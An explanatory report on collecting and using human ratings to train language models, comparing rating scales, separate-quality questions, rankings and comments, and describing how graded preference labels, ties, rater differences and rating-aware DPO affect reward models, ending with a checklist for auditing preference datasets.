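GPT-4o-mini's scores are a smaller concern. Two experts judged 50 replies and agreed with its scores 85% of the time, and scoring errors would favour one scale only if they differed between the conditions. A test of general knowledge showed no clear side effects. Accuracy rose by an average of 0.1 percentage points after five-point training and fell by 0.5 after two-point training, with some models improving and others getting worse under both.

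On the most cautious reading, merging five points into three lost about 7% of the improvement, and merging them into two lost about 18%. A developer who already has five-point answers should probably keep them unmerged. A developer who hasn't yet collected any still needs a pilot that shows different people different scales.

### One overall question or several separate ones

A developer can ask about accuracy, clarity and tact separately instead of adding more points to one question's scale. Depending on what the developer needs to know, this can do anything from adding no information to multiplying it by the number of qualities.

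If the developer needs only the total of ten independent, equally important qualities, one thumbs answer about the total from a flawless rater removes 64% of the total's variance. Ten thumbs answers, one for each quality, remove 64% of the variance in each quality and therefore also 64% of the variance in the total, so the developer gains nothing from the nine additional answers. A single five-star answer about the total would remove 92%.

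If the developer needs the ten separate scores, the overall thumbs question removes 6.4% of their variance and the ten separate questions remove 64%, ten times as much. A developer who knows roughly how to weight the qualities but may change the weights later falls between these extremes.

Separate questions can also average out rater error. Suppose the overall score is the average of $d$ qualities, and a rater makes errors of the same size about each quality as about the whole. If the errors on any two qualities have correlation $r$, the average of the $d$ answers is as informative as

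$$\frac{d}{1+(d-1)r}$$

answers to the overall question. With five qualities, this is 5 if the errors are independent, 1.67 if the correlation is 0.5 and 1 if the errors are identical. Identical errors would occur if a rater formed one impression of the reply and copied it into every box.

The participants in the toxicity study did distinguish between qualities when they rated each reply on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Of the replies they called emotionally aware, they also called 20.8% toxic and 33.5% stereotypically biased, which a single overall rating would have hidden. Asking about both good and bad qualities also helped Ali and colleagues find careless raters, since someone who strongly agrees that a reply is both helpful and toxic may not have read it.

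In training, however, the ratings of different qualities overlapped considerably. Training on emotional awareness ratings alone reduced toxicity by about 0.146, which is 60% of the reduction from training on toxicity ratings. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, compared with 0.083 from training on emotional awareness ratings. A developer with a small budget could have collected only one of the two sets of ratings and obtained much of the improvement in both qualities.

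When Ali and colleagues put the preference pairs for both qualities into one training set, toxicity fell by only 0.159 and emotional awareness rose by 0.084, no better than before. If one reply was less toxic but also less emotionally aware than another, the combined data could contain both rankings of the pair, without labels showing which quality each ranking was about. Separate ratings help only if the training method takes into account which quality each one measures.

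### When separate ratings did not help

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested separate ratings in a reward model for generated images. They used about 5,000 images, each rated overall by nine people on a four-point scale. One reward model learned directly from the average overall rating. Others first predicted up to twelve qualities, such as whether the image was photorealistic or matched the objects in the prompt, and then used a weighted sum of these predictions to predict the overall rating.

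The model with only overall ratings predicted people's judgments of new images better. It also required less data, since the others needed the separate scores too. When the researchers used two of the reward models to pick images and asked people to compare the picks, people preferred the overall model's image 25.6% of the time and the twelve-quality model's image 24.9% of the time, and were unsure in the remaining 49.5%.

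PaLI, a model that answers questions about images, scored eight of the twelve qualities, and an automatic question-and-answer method scored the other four. People didn't supply any of these scores, so the results don't show that people's separate ratings would be useless. The scores may not match what people would have said, and people may also have cared about something that wasn't on the list.

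Such omissions mattered because the reward model predicted the overall rating only from twelve numbers summarising each image, and couldn't use anything those numbers missed. It combined the numbers in a weighted sum, which can't represent a preference such as liking bright images only up to a point. The model trained on overall ratings had neither restriction.

A second experiment supports the idea that the choice of qualities matters. Collins and colleagues replaced people's overall ratings with an artificial rule that checked whether an image was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. They compared three lists of qualities:

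- With exactly these three qualities, the two-stage model did better than a model trained on the rule's final verdict.
- With the other five image qualities added, there was little further benefit.
- With only the other five, performance dropped sharply.

PaLI's scores also determined the verdict, so a mismatch between the model's judgments and people's could not affect the result. The experiment shows that separate ratings can help when the developer knows the right qualities, but not how to find those qualities for real raters.

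People in the study also took much longer to judge some qualities than others. They took an average of 52.7 seconds to say which of two images was better overall and 56.1 seconds to say which was more distorted. The other seven image qualities took 13 to 24 seconds each. Judging all eight qualities would take about 186 seconds, or 3.5 times as long as the overall question. People were unsure about "funny" in 98.6% of cases, so asking about it was almost useless for these images.

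The list of qualities should be short. A developer can pilot a longer list than necessary, drop the qualities people are usually unsure about, and check whether the rest predict the overall rating on new replies. The form should keep the overall question, because only that question can reveal that an important quality is missing from the list.

### Rankings, best-of-k choices and comments

A developer can also get more information from each rater by showing more replies at once. Ranking four replies gives six comparisons, but these carry less information than six independent comparisons because some follow from others. For example, a rater who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C.

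The extended Bradley-Terry model gives a better estimate. When $m$ replies are almost equally good, choosing the best one gives a total information of $1 - 1/m$ about their scores, or 1/2 for a pair. Ranking four replies amounts to choosing the best of four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. This gives a total of 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.92, which is about 3.8 times the information from a pair.

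| Task | Replies to read | Information, in independent comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 2 | 1 |
| Two comparisons with no reply in common | 4 | 2 |
| Best of four | 4 | 1.5 |
| Ranking of four | 4 | 3.8 |

If reading a reply takes 40 seconds and choosing between two takes another 10, a comparison takes 90 seconds. Ranking four replies takes 160 seconds of reading plus the time to sort them, so it gives more information per second than comparisons if sorting takes less than about three minutes. Raters may lose interest once they have placed the best replies. If they order the last two at random, the ranking gives as much information as 2.8 comparisons, and sorting has to take less than about a minute and a half for ranking to remain more efficient.

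Choosing the best of four replies provides less information about their scores than two separate comparisons, although the rater reads four replies either way. Best-of-four makes sense if the developer only wants to find the best reply, which would take at least three pairwise comparisons. Choosing among three or more replies can also reveal groups of users with opposite tastes, which a single pairwise comparison per user can't do.

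None of these tasks replaces a rating against a standard or a willingness-to-pay price when the decision needs one.

Raters can use written comments to point out problems the developer never thought to ask about, so comments are a good way to find qualities to include on a form. They are harder to use in large numbers because someone has to sort them into categories before counting them, and those categories are another limited set of options. It is also unclear what a rater thought about qualities they didn't mention. If a rater writes only "too long", the reply may have been accurate, or the rater may not have checked its accuracy.

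If reading a response and giving it a thumbs up or down takes 50 seconds, and writing a comment takes another 90, asking every rater for a comment nearly triples the total rating time. Asking one in ten raises it by 18%. The developer should choose this tenth at random, since people who volunteer comments may be the most annoyed or the most pleased.

### Three formats on one budget

Suppose a developer has 100 hours of paid rating time for 200 replies and wants to keep those with a score above 1. The developer can ask raters for a thumbs up or down, a rating out of five stars, or a rating out of five stars for each of four qualities whose average is the overall score. Reading a reply takes 45 seconds. In a pilot, the standard deviation of rater error is 10% higher with stars than with thumbs, which lowers the information in a star rating at the cutoff from 0.86 to 0.72. Errors on different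 qualities are correlated at 0.5, so four quality ratings give as much information as 1.6 overall ratings.

| | Thumbs | Five stars | Five stars for four qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per form, with reading | 50 | 55 | 85 |
| Forms in 100 hours | 7,200 | 6,545 | 4,235 |
| Share of forms that are usable | 98% | 97% | 90% |
| Information per form at the cutoff | 0.44 | 0.72 | 1.15 |
| Total information | 3,100 | 4,570 | 4,380 |

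With five-star ratings, the standard error of each reply's score is about 0.21, compared with 0.25 for thumbs ratings. By the formula for decision loss, five-star ratings lose about a third less value.

The lead over four separate qualities is only 4%, and it reverses if the correlation between the errors is below about 0.47. A small pilot can't measure the correlation that precisely, so the developer should choose between the two formats on other grounds.

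The order would be different with unpaid users. If 12% of them answered a thumbs request, 6% gave stars and 3% rated four qualities, thumbs would be the best choice, because the information per person asked would be 0.053 for thumbs, 0.043 for stars and 0.035 for the four qualities.

For the paid raters, a mixture may be better than any of the three. The developer may later want a version for doctors that gives accuracy more weight, which overall stars alone wouldn't support. Suppose the developer spends 80 hours on overall stars and 20 hours on a 95-second form that asks for the overall rating and all four qualities. If 90% of the longer forms are usable, they yield about 680 sets of separate ratings, or 3.4 per reply. That is too few to rank individual replies on accuracy, but enough to estimate how the qualities relate to each other and to the overall rating. The mixture gives up at most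 9% of the information about overall quality.

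## Keeping the detail when answers are pooled and used for training

A developer can pay raters for detailed answers and then train on little more than which reply won. For Llama 3 (2024), Meta's raters marked the reply they preferred as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that post-training treated the top two ratings as the same and discarded pairs with the other two ratings. Four possible ratings for each of two replies make eight possible answers, which can carry up to 3 bits. After the top two ratings are merged, each pair kept for training carries at most 1 bit.

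### Grades that don't reach training

Raters contradict themselves most often on pairs of answers that are close in quality, so dropping those pairs removes many wrong labels. It can also remove the hardest examples. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a case of this in coding data, where an earlier version of Llama 3, rather than human raters, gave each sample one point for correctness and one for style. Meta kept only samples with both points. Benchmark results fell at first, mainly because the filter removed too many challenging prompts.

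Meta had used the grades more fully in its previous model. The reward model in *Llama 2* (2023) learned from the loss

$$-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m),$$

where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected replies, $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve, and the margin $m$ is larger for stronger preferences. With a margin of 3, a score gap of 3 has a loss of 0.69, the same as a gap of 0 without a margin. Training therefore keeps widening the gap. The margin made the reward model more accurate on clearly different replies, but it also pushed scores towards two extremes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Meta removed the margin for Llama 3, having found that it helped less as the amount of data grew.

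The size of the margin matters too. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compared several margins in DPO. The model predicted 64.0% of test preferences correctly when the margin was a rescaled version of the score gap, 61.3% when it was the raw gap, and 61.5% when it was fixed at 1. But in another experiment, which evaluated the replies the models wrote, the raw gap did better than the rescaled one.

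Reports from 2025 and 2026 suggest that developers still discard much of the detail. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is to reduce graded answers to a chosen and a rejected reply. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, raters are instructed to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair and write down their main reason, but training uses only the forced choice.

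Merging answers can be harmless if the developer only needs to rank models. For *Command A* (2025), a language model from Cohere, raters compared replies on a five-point scale. Cohere then counted strong and slight wins equally and each tie as half a win. Scoring with all five points gave the same ranking, though the finer scale helped raters feel confident in their answers. This was an evaluation, so it doesn't show that merging is harmless in training.

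### Turning grades into target probabilities

Liu and colleagues keep the grades by giving each answer a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, which stands for the share of people who would prefer reply A. The reward model then minimises

$$-Z\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-Z)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta)),$$

where $\Delta$ is A's score minus B's. If $Z$ can only be 0 or 1, this is the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

| Answer | Target $Z$ | Score gap with the lowest loss |
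|---|---|---|
| A better | 1 | As large as possible |
| A slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Same | 0.5 | 0 |
| A slightly worse | 0.25 | −1.10 |
| A worse | 0 | As far below 0 as possible |

Suppose a rater calls A slightly better and the reward model scores A 3 points above B. The loss is 0.80 and would fall to 0.56 if the gap were 1.10, so training narrows the gap. If the developer had merged the answer into "A better", the loss would be 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.29 at 1.10, so training would widen the gap. Ties also become useful, because training on them moves the two scores closer together.

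The method's one assumption, the unbiasedness condition, is that for every prompt and pair of replies, the average of $Z$ over raters equals the share of the population that prefers A. If that share is 80%, each of the menus below can produce the right average. In these examples, raters use only the two answers nearest to 0.8.

| Menu | Answers | Variance of $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 80% "A better", 20% "A worse" | 0.16 |
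| Three answers | 60% "A better", 40% "same" | 0.06 |
| Five answers | 20% "A better", 80% "A slightly better" | 0.01 |

The loss is linear in $Z$, so its average depends only on the average of $Z$. With unlimited data, all three menus would therefore lead to the same reward model. With limited data, the finer labels give the reward model less noise to fit.

Liu and colleagues prove this with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. A standard bound on the error for new data grows with this quantity. A developer can recreate two-answer data from graded data by replacing each 0.75 with a 1 three times out of four and with a 0 otherwise. The two-answer label is then the graded label plus random error that averages to zero. Rademacher complexity is an average of the best fit that any model in the class achieves, and adding such error can't lower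 that average. The bound for graded labels is therefore never higher than the bound for two-answer labels. The same argument applies to DPO.

The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is or that every longer menu beats every shorter one. For example, if the population is evenly split, a three-answer menu can give $Z = 0.5$ every time, while a four-answer menu without a tie has to alternate between 0.25 and 0.75, which adds noise.

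### Results for finer labels and ties

Liu and colleagues tested the method by training two small reward models on pairs from a public dataset. A larger reward model supplied a probability for each pair, and the researchers drew labels at random so that their average matched that probability. No person gave graded answers. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a separate test for reward models.

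| Training labels | Llama model, 1 billion parameters | Gemma model, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three answers | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five answers | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from the third answer. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were under one percentage point, about as large as the variation between runs. The simulated labels also satisfied the unbiasedness condition by construction, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when real raters violate it.

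A second experiment kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Training on 25% to 75% ties gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset than training on none. Results on RewardBench were mixed. With 50% ties, for example, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 76.6% to 75.5% and the Gemma model's from 83.2% to 82.8%. With only ties, both models failed, because giving every reply the same score fits such data perfectly.

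Ties made the predicted probabilities much more realistic. Without them, the Llama model picked the right reply 92% of the time, but its average loss against the larger model's probabilities was 1.04, worse than the 0.69 it would have had by answering 50% to everything. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this overconfidence. With 25% ties, the loss was 0.33.

### When "slightly better" means different things

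The choice of target values has a large effect. For "slightly better", the published summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* gives 60% as an example, the paper's proposed guideline for raters uses 75%, and its five-answer experiment uses 80%. These correspond to score gaps of 0.41, 1.10 and 1.39, so the largest gap for the same answer is more than three times the smallest.

Raters also use the same scale very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert judgments of aesthetics, raters' mean scores on a five-point scale ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One rater gave a 1 or a 5 in 10% of cases, while another did so in 81%. When the experts compared pairs, the share that each called a tie ranged from 0% to 25.7%.

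Suppose 75% of people prefer A, cautious raters all answer "slightly better", and bold raters all answer "better". If there are equally many cautious and bold raters, the average of $Z$ is 0.875 instead of 0.75, and the fitted gap is 1.95 instead of 1.10. The error is worse if the bold raters mostly judge pairs that differ in style and the cautious ones judge medical advice, because training will exaggerate style relative to safety.

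The condition can fail even when all raters use the words in the same way. If two replies are identical except that one corrects a typing error, nearly everyone will prefer the corrected reply, but only slightly. The average of $Z$ is then about 0.75, although the share who prefer the corrected reply is close to 1. This happens because each rater's answer describes the size of the improvement but is interpreted as the share of people who prefer the reply.

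Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the reply. This gives the label one meaning, but raters must predict other people's opinions instead of reporting their own. They may do this badly, and the answers still won't show how much an improvement is worth. A developer can estimate the thresholds between answers from the data instead of using fixed values, but must still correct for differences between raters with a separate adjustment for each one.

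### Learning how to pool answers

If a developer knows who gave each answer, a model can learn how each rater uses the scale. Kagrecha and colleagues tested this with 39 crowdworkers in Thailand, who all answered 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale from −5 to 5. One question asked how comfortable they felt discussing politics with relatives of other generations. The researchers used answers from up to 20 workers to predict the distribution of the other 19 workers' answers.

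The simple method was regularized averaging, which mixes the observed answers with a typical distribution to avoid extreme estimates from a few people. For each point $y$ on the scale, it estimates the share of people who answer $y$ or lower as

$$Q(y) = \gamma Q_0(y) + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\text{number of answers at or below } y}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of people asked, $Q_0$ is the typical distribution and $\gamma$ is its weight.

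To estimate any one point, this formula uses only whether each answer is at or below that point. Suppose three people answer −4, −1 and 3, and the developer wants the share at or below 0. Averaging gives two out of three, as it would for answers of −1, −1 and 5. But if the second person usually answers −4, their −1 is unusually favourable and suggests that other people's answers will be positive. A method that has learned this person's habits can use that information.

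Kagrecha and colleagues trained a small neural network to use the detail in people's answers when pooling them. On five-point answers, it needed about 44% fewer people to match regularized averaging, roughly 10 instead of 18. On 11-point answers, it needed about 54% fewer. On yes-or-no answers, it needed about 17 people instead of 18, because those answers had almost no additional detail to use.

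The workers saw only the 11-point scale. The researchers merged the workers' answers to create the shorter scales, and for the yes-or-no version they assigned each neutral answer to one side at random. The experiment therefore measures what a developer loses by merging answers before pooling them, not how people would answer on a shorter scale.

Developers who train reward models usually want the share of people who prefer one reply, not the whole distribution. To estimate a similar quantity in the same survey data, the network needed 29% fewer people than averaging did when answers were on a five-point scale, and 36% fewer on an 11-point scale. However, the network also needs extra answers for training. In an example from the paper, averaging takes 20 answers on each of 10,000 questions, or 200,000 in total. The network takes 14 on each, plus 20 more on each of 1,000 training questions,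 for a total of 160,000, which is 20% fewer.

The saving depends on the same people answering every question. Preference datasets often have one answer per pair from a changing group of raters, so the network would have to work with most answers missing. Kagrecha and colleagues didn't test that case or train a reward model on the pooled answers.

### Adding ratings to preference training

A developer who has both comparisons and ratings can use them together. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, propose a method called Ratings DPO (RDPO). It looks for the model that maximises the average of

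$$r + \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\hat r,$$

minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model. Here $r$ is the reward that training infers from the comparisons, $\hat r$ is the rating, and a smaller $\beta_1$ places more trust in the ratings. This leads to the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\Delta_\theta - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}\,\Delta_{\hat r}\right).$$

$\Delta_\theta$ is the change in the chosen reply's log-probability due to training minus the change in the rejected reply's. $\Delta_{\hat r}$ is the chosen reply's rating minus the rejected reply's. The formula has the same form as the Llama 2 loss, with a margin proportional to the rating gap.

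The guarantee limits how far the trained model falls short of the best one. Up to a constant, the shortfall is at most

$$\sqrt{C\,\min\{E_{\text{DPO}},\,E_{\text{ratings}}\}},$$

where $C$ grows when the data cover the model's possible replies poorly. $E_{\text{DPO}}$ is the error term for learning from comparisons alone, and it shrinks as their number grows. $E_{\text{ratings}}$ is the mean squared error of the rating gaps, which doesn't shrink just because the dataset gets larger. Accurate ratings therefore help most when comparisons are scarce, and bad ones needn't make the bound worse than DPO's. To get this protection, however, the developer must set $\beta_1$ to $\beta E_{\text{ratings}}/E_{\text{DPO}}$, and neither error is known in practice.

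Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings of the chosen and rejected replies in 10% and 30% of the training data. When trust in the ratings was high ($\beta_1 = 1/40$), performance fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, but when it was low ($\beta_1 = 1/10$), performance hardly changed. The difference follows from the formula, in which a swap at $\beta = 0.1$ and a rating gap of 2 changes the margin from 8 to −8 under high trust, but only from 2 to −2 under low trust. With a margin of −8, the model can favour the wrong reply by 4 and still have a loss of only 0.02, so training barely corrects it.

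With the original ratings, RDPO had the highest win rate in three of six tests and came second or third in the others. The tests covered three language models and two benchmarks. AI models both supplied the ratings and judged the tests, so the results don't show how much ratings from people would help.

RDPO needs a rating gap for every pair. A second method, ML-RDPO, adds a separate squared-error term for the ratings to the ordinary DPO loss, so it can leave that term out where a rating is missing. With ratings for only half of the pairs, it did better than DPO. Its guarantee assumes that rating errors are normally distributed, average to zero and don't depend on the rater's choice. The last assumption fails if the same person misreads a reply and then gives both the choice and the rating. Both methods use only the gap between ratings, so they can't distinguish two good replies from two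 bad ones.

### What a single score leaves out

Giving each reply a single score for all raters loses information even when the labels are perfect. Suppose a third of raters rank three replies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

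*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same pooled preferences to show how information is lost. In the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score gap of 0.69. The three majorities form a loop, so matching them would require gaps that add up to 2.08, but score gaps around a loop always add up to 0. The best fit therefore gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. This loses 0.08 bits per comparison, which is all the information the majorities provide about which reply will win.

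A finer menu of answers doesn't solve this problem. Under the unbiasedness condition, the average label for each pair equals the share of people who prefer the first reply, whatever the menu. Graded answers therefore reduce the noise around the three majorities but don't remove the loop. If people reported exact value gaps instead, the averages would always add up to 0 around a loop, so a single score for each reply could represent them. But the averages still wouldn't show which people prefer which reply.

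A reward model can also lose information earlier, when it converts a reply into the internal features from which it computes the score. Dong and colleagues prove that the total loss beyond unavoidable randomness is the sum of two parts:

- The embedding loss arises when the features make different replies look the same.
- The agreement cost arises when no single score fits the preferences between the replies that the model can tell apart.

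The whole 0.08 bits is embedding loss if the features in the example make A and C look identical, and agreement cost if they distinguish all three replies. Richer features move the loss from embedding loss to agreement cost without reducing the total.

In tests on simulated preferences and on people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the features became richer. The total loss was often lowest at an intermediate level of richness. This isn't a good reason to prefer a coarse model, because a model with richer features can always reproduce the scores of a coarser one, so with a perfect fit its total loss can't be higher. The rise in total loss beyond the intermediate level probably came from how the researchers fitted or estimated the scores. A developer who wants to reduce the agreement cost needs to predict preferences for separate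 groups of raters, or at least record how divided the raters are.

### Auditing a dataset

An auditor needs the answers as raters gave them, with an anonymous identifier for each rater. If only the chosen and rejected replies survive, no later method can recover the grades. With the original answers, these checks are useful:

1. Count what the training set leaves out. For each original answer, list how many pairs the developer kept, merged or dropped. Read a sample of the dropped pairs to see whether they are mostly careless answers or mostly difficult prompts.

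2. Tabulate each rater's answers. Large differences in the use of ties and extreme answers suggest different thresholds, unless the raters judged different kinds of replies.

3. Test whether strength predicts other people's choices. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does this for HelpSteer3, a public dataset from Nvidia. It sets one rater aside, keeps only pairs with at least three raters where all the others chose the same reply, and checks whether a stronger preference among the others makes the remaining rater more likely to agree. The result supports using the strength labels, but it doesn't show that the steps between them are equal. Leaving the rater out is essential. When the researchers tested the labels on the same answers that had produced them, agreement was 100% at every strength.

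4. Check the target values. Have one random group of raters make forced choices and another give graded answers on the same pairs. The average of $Z$ in the second group should match the share who chose A in the first. With 200 people in each group, the share has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, so it helps to pool similar pairs.

5. Train with the real strengths, with all strengths merged, and with the strengths shuffled among pairs while the winners stay the same. If shuffled strengths work as well as real ones, the improvement comes from softer targets and not from anything the raters reported.

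6. Vary the trust placed in ratings, and repeat the training after swapping 10% of them. Choose the setting by fresh judgments from people, since the same ratings can't reveal their own errors.

7. Let the reward model use the rater's identifier, and see whether it predicts the winner better on new pairs from the same raters. A clear improvement means that one score per reply is hiding lasting differences between people.
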